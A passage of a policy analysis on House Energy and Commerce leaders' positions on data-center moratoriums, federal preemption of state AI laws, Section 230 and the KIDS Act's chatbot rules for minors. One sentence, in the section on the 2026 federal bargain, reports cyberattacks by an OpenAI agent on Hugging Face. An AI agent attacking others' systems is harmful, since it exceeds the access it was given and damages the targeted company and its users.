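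Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced her own moratorium bill that day. It would stop the construction of new data centers and the expansion of existing ones until Congress passes comprehensive legislation on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The pollution and electricity rules that might satisfy Pallone wouldn't be enough to end her moratorium. In late August, neither he nor Matsui was among the 15 sponsors on LegiScan's page for the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

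Pallone's main reason was cost. He cited a Berkeley Lab report that data centers could use more than 15 percent of the nation's electricity by 2030, and said power prices had risen 18 percent since Trump's inauguration. He said data centers' electricity cost mid-Atlantic customers over $9 billion in 2025.

The 18 percent figure doesn't show how much data centers raised prices, because fuel costs and grid repairs also raise them. The $9 billion figure is better evidence because it closely matches an estimate by the regional grid's independent market monitor of how much data centers added to the cost of keeping enough power plants available. That is roughly $140 for each of the region's 67 million people, although businesses pay part of it.

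He also objected to pollution from diesel generators, constant noise, and approvals that ignored water use. Four towns in his district, Asbury Park, Red Bank, Old Bridge and Sayreville, had already sought their own moratoriums. He told Siegel that this local opposition had led him to call for a national moratorium.

### The objections and Pallone's reply

Guthrie's spokesperson called a moratorium "not the answer" and said it could slow American innovation in competition with China (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*). Kathy Castor of Florida, the Energy Subcommittee's top Democrat, said she understood Pallone's position but didn't think Congress could "just stop everything now". House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said he hadn't discussed a moratorium with Pallone. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said his caucus wanted data centers to pay their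 fair share but had not opposed building them.

The UA, a union of plumbers and pipefitters who build data centers, objected to the loss of work. Its *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026) said Pallone had "blindsided allies and opponents alike".

When asked about his party's leaders, Pallone told Siegel that everyone was concerned about data centers. This doesn't answer Castor, who shared the concern but rejected the remedy. Pallone also dismissed a Republican investigation into whether Beijing was behind the opposition, saying his constituents were "real people, with real worries". He may well be right about them, but that doesn't address Guthrie's objection that a delay would help Chinese companies, whatever caused it.

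Pallone answered the objections better by softening his demand. In his July 20 *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Pallone (2026) said "we may need a moratorium" if Congress failed to pass sufficient guardrails. Later that month, he told Siegel in an interview that he would first pursue pollution rules, standards for where data centers may go, and protections for electricity customers. He contrasted this with New York, which had paused new permits while it worked out its rules.

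In her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* at the same July markup, Matsui (2026) asked for a "comprehensive framework" for siting, building and operating data centers. She wanted them to run on clean power, pay for upgrades to local water systems, avoid forests and wetlands, and deal openly with nearby communities. She did not mention a moratorium and appears to have taken no public position on one. Her goals are close to Pallone's guardrails, and the main difference is the threat he attaches to them. A long halt would be awkward for Matsui because she argues that America should strengthen its AI infrastructure.

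Both leaders called the bills before the committee a good start. The main one, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would make states consider requiring large power users to pay the full cost of the new plants and lines they need. States could still reject the requirement. The committee approved the bill unanimously, but Senate Democrats blocked it after Schumer called it "toothless", as Edwards reported.

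### After the election

On November 17, a group of House Democrats, including Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, called for Ocasio-Cortez's bill to pass, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* that Guthrie remained firmly opposed a day later. Pallone does not appear to have publicly renewed or withdrawn his threat since the vote, so his July position is the best guide to his current view.

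The Democratic victory makes hearings on a moratorium more likely, but Trump could still veto a moratorium bill. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of the Senate and, if every member voted, 290 votes in the House, about 40 more than the Democrats are expected to have. Companies therefore have little reason to expect a national halt before 2029.

AI companies have reason to take Pallone's inquiries seriously. Over four months in 2026, his staff met companies including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta to ask about energy use and pollution. In July he wrote to Elon Musk about SpaceXAI's Colossus data centers in Tennessee and Mississippi. The letter followed a briefing that House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Demands Answers from SpaceXAI About Its Data Center Threats* (2026) called "woefully inadequate". If he becomes chairman, he will be able to seek answers by subpoena.

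## Where the leaders divide and agree: state AI laws and child safety

These leaders disagree more about state AI laws than about any other AI question. In 2025 Guthrie, Hudson and Latta voted for a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws, and Matsui and Pallone voted against it. The leaders have agreed more on child safety. For example, Guthrie and Pallone negotiated a child safety bill in 2026, though Matsui voted against it.

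### The moratorium in 2025

The state AI moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term covered software whose scores or recommendations shape human decisions, including older products such as programs that rank job applicants.

States could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any comparable technology. A fraud statute would have remained in force because it applies whether or not the fraud involves AI, but a rule that employers must tell applicants when AI screens them would generally have become unenforceable. The version the House passed also exempted laws that carry criminal penalties.

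Republicans on the full committee approved the proposal on May 14, 2025, over Democratic opposition, and the House passed the reconciliation bill containing it by 215 to 214 on May 22. Guthrie, Hudson and Latta voted yes, while Matsui and Pallone voted no. Those votes are weak evidence of their views on AI because the bill also cut taxes and Medicaid. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it and later said she hadn't known the moratorium was there. The evidence is clearer for Guthrie, whose committee drafted the provision, and for Hudson, who defended its reasoning at his June hearing. For Latta, the main evidence is his vote, along with his earlier bill to override state rules on self-driving cars.

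Pallone hoped that the Senate's limits on reconciliation bills would block the moratorium. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got around those limits by tying the ban to federal broadband money, and the Senate's parliamentarian allowed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz but then abandoned it, saying it would let technology companies keep exploiting children and creative artists. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove it because the deal had failed, so the margin overstates how many senators opposed preemption altogether.

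### Colorado, California and the patchwork

At the June 2025 hearing, Hudson told Chip Pickering, the INCOMPAS chief executive, that Republicans worried about "a patchwork of State regulations", and asked him about Colorado. The state's 2024 law required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Pickering replied that Colorado's governor, the Democrat Jared Polis, objected to the law, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript. He added that state legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills, and described the moratorium as a pause that would give Congress time to write a national framework.

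Colorado was a shrewd example because its Democratic governor shared the Republicans' concern. But the law had not yet taken effect, so it was evidence only of what companies feared. The legislature later postponed the start date to June 2026, so a state can evidently reconsider its own AI law without Congress forbidding such laws.

The figure of 1,000 overstates how much states regulate AI, since most bills never become law. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, and some of these only set up studies or governed the states' own agencies. A few laws can still cause trouble if they conflict, or if a company finds it easiest to follow one large state's rules everywhere.

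Pickering had a better argument about small companies. He said large companies can afford lawyers to track the rules of 50 states, while new entrants suffer most. A state can reduce that burden by exempting small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Matsui's counterexample was California, which she said had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies as well as "commonsense safeguards". This, too, is limited evidence, because the companies gathered around the Bay Area's universities and investors before the state adopted most of its important AI laws. California's success shows that an AI industry can coexist with some regulation, but not that regulation helped, and laws this recent have had little time to do harm.

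She then asked Asad Ramzanali, the witness from Vanderbilt, what the moratorium would do. He said that states had gone after scams and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and had required transparency so that people know when problems arise. He added that companies that behave responsibly have no reason to fear such laws. The House version of the moratorium would have left criminal bans on deepfakes and ordinary fraud laws in place. But it would have stopped states from enforcing most disclosure rules and civil protections written for AI, including those Pallone listed for health care, housing and employment.

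Pallone objected mainly that Republicans had "absolutely no national bill ready to go" to replace the state laws they would block. Matsui objected especially to a ban without strong federal guardrails. A year earlier, Pallone had accepted preemption in the privacy bill, which offered people new federal rights in return. The two parties' leaders therefore disagreed more about what states should get in exchange for preemption than about whether Congress may ever override them. The moratorium offered nothing in exchange. It would also have given companies relief from state laws, which would have weakened their reasons to support a federal one.

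Ramzanali also used the railroads as a precedent for state action. They had charged farmers more for short hauls than they charged large companies to ship across the country, and states banned the practice before Congress did. But before Congress acted, the Supreme Court ruled in *Wabash* (1886) that a state could not regulate rates on journeys that crossed its borders, partly because differing state rules would burden commerce. That reasoning is close to Hudson's complaint about a patchwork. Congress passed its law a little over three months later, in 1887. The moratorium could have left a similar gap between state and federal rules for ten years.

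### The search for a federal bargain in 2026

In December 2025, after House Republican leaders failed to add preemption of state AI laws to a defense bill, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. An executive order can't override state laws, so Republicans still needed an act of Congress to preempt them.

On June 4, 2026, two members of the full committee, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a 269-page bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would override California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data,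 and part of a California law on watermarks for AI content.

The draft would have replaced frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules that state attorneys general could enforce. It would have required developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

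This was much closer to the trade that Pallone had said was missing in 2025. But the line between development and use is hard to draw. Companies build watermarking into their systems, for instance, but it is meant to protect people who later see the content. Safety groups argued that the preemption would reach further than its wording suggested. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a floor for state AI laws into a ceiling.

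Ted Lieu of California, vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, was the leading Democrat who undercut the draft. He had led the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte in 2024 and now helped lead the Democratic commission on AI, which announced the same day that it could not support a draft that "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The commission said many of the groups it had consulted did not think the text could even serve as a basis for talks, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the country's main labor federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the preemption.

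Lieu agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but said a bill needed consensus. He also said the commission spoke only for itself, so although Pallone is one of its ex officio co-chairs, its statement is not good evidence of his view of the draft. Lieu promised Democratic leaders a separate framework by the end of the year.

The draft also lacked full Republican support. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, favored preemption but said he would look to Guthrie and his committee for AI legislation. Guthrie had promised a framework both parties could accept. By early December, the main proposals on frontier AI still came from other members.

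Obernolte and Trahan tried again in July with the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill drawn from the June draft. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

Although Lieu rejected the June draft, he joined both of its sponsors in September in a letter urging House leaders to pass legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. The letter followed cyberattacks by an OpenAI agent on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ten members signed it, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Guthrie, Hudson, Matsui and Pallone did not sign, but so few members did that their absence means little.

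By December the terms of the debate had moved toward the Democrats' position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major frontier AI proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. None has passed. Leaving those state laws in place makes the bills easier for Democrats to support, but it would not create the national uniformity that Guthrie and Hudson wanted from a federal law.

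### Section 230 and the Take It Down Act

The leaders have cooperated more on harm to individuals, sometimes in ways that do not match their positions on state law. In May 2024 McMorris Rodgers and Pallone released a draft bill to end Section 230 on December 31, 2025, hoping the deadline would force technology companies to negotiate a replacement. Latta's subcommittee held a hearing on the draft that month.

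The draft would have settled part of the argument over chatbots, because AI companies could no longer have invoked Section 230 when sued over a chatbot's output. Small websites could also have been sued over their users' posts if Congress missed the deadline. They had good reason to worry about that after the privacy bill collapsed a month later. The committee never voted on the draft, and Section 230 remains in force.

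Section 230 overrides state liability law, so ending it would have given state courts more power over technology companies. A Republican chair helped write a bill that would have removed one of the most important preemption rules in internet law. Under her successor, the committee approved the state AI moratorium almost exactly a year later.

The Take It Down Act, by contrast, became law. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Websites that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces the removal requirement.

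The full committee approved the bill by 49 to 1 in April 2025. The House passed it later that month by 409 to 2, with only Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison opposed. None of the committee's leaders voted against it. Trump signed it in May, and the removal rules took effect a year later. Civil liberties groups warned that the 48-hour limit would lead websites to take down lawful material without checking. Members of both parties still accepted a fairly demanding federal rule, and the law does not expressly override state laws on the subject.

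### Children and chatbots: the KIDS Act

Preemption delayed a broader agreement on children's safety. In March 2026, Guthrie's committee combined 12 bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which he sponsored. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* reported that the committee approved it 28 to 24, with every Democrat, including Matsui and Pallone, voting no.

The Democrats argued that the bill would override too many state laws without a strong enough federal standard to replace them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). In May a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general similarly warned that the bill would preempt state regulation of AI chatbots and replace it with ineffective federal rules, according to *Don’t Call It Kids’ Safety if Kids Aren’t Safe* (2026), from the California Attorney General's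 office.

Guthrie and Pallone announced a compromise on June 22. The new version would let states adopt stricter protections than the federal ones. It also added privacy rules for children and teenagers, including a ban on individually targeted advertising, and a register of companies that trade in minors' data. Many of the bill's duties would apply when a company should have known that a user was a minor, whereas the March version had required actual knowledge or willful disregard.

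*Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) describes the chatbot provisions. A chatbot would have to tell minors that it is not a person, both at the start of a session and whenever they ask. It would also have to give them details of suicide and crisis hotlines and suggest a break after three hours, and it could not claim to be a licensed professional, such as a doctor. Companies would need policies to address threats of violence, sexual exploitation, and drugs and gambling. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the rules. The bill would also require a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, and it would leave Section 230 unchanged.

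These requirements are modest, and several resemble those in a California law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. That law also requires disclosure, measures to deal with suicidal users, and a reminder to minors every three hours to take a break. Unlike the KIDS Act, it lets people who suffer harm sue the company. Under the March version, similar duties with weaker enforcement could have replaced California's law. The June version would let California keep stronger protections.

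The House passed the new version on June 29 by 267 to 117. Republicans voted 162 to 32 in favor and Democrats 104 to 85, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 29, 2026* (2026). Guthrie had brought the bill up under a fast-track procedure that requires support from two-thirds of those voting, so he needed more than 90 Democrats and had a strong reason to accept Pallone's terms on state law.

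Guthrie and Pallone celebrated the House's passage of the KIDS Act in a joint statement, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Leaders Celebrate House Passage of KIDS Act* (2026). OurCongress' *House vote house-119-2-228* (2026) lists Matsui among the members who voted no, but not Hudson or Latta. Because 47 members did not vote, this doesn't establish that Hudson and Latta voted yes.

### Protections or preemption?

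The change between March and June suggests that preemption was the main obstacle to agreement between Guthrie and Pallone. It can't have been the only one, because the same deal also included the privacy rules and the tougher standard of knowledge. Pallone called the new bill "a floor, not the ceiling" and said states could still impose a duty of care, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). A duty of care here is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to keep a product's design from harming children.

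The KIDS Act has no duty of care. It requires platforms to have "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of dangers than the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act covers, leaving out eating disorders, anxiety and depression. This disagreement is about the protections themselves, and it does not follow party lines. Blackburn, a Republican, sponsors the Senate bill, and her main partner is Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Free speech groups oppose both approaches because they think the government would end up deciding how websites may present lawful speech.

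Matsui does not appear to have explained her vote publicly. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who also voted no, said the attorneys general's warning had "weighed heavily" on her, according to Politico's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026). The attorneys general had written to Congress before the compromise, though. Lieu voted yes and called the bill "a good first step". Allowing stronger state laws won over Pallone but not all Democrats.

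Some senators also doubted that the new language protected the states. Maria Cantwell of Washington said it would have prevented landmark cases against social media companies in California, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Kathy Castor, who worked on the House bill, said it preserved parents' ability to go to court. Pallone's statement of intent would help a judge choose between those readings, but judges generally give more weight to the text.

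On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It was one of four child safety bills the committee advanced that day, some of which addressed chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Blackburn had meanwhile been working with the White House on a package that could override some state AI laws, but Guthrie and Pallone had kept such an override out of their package. The two chambers do not appear to have settled their differences since. Unless they do so before January 3, the KIDS Act will expire with the 119th Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.
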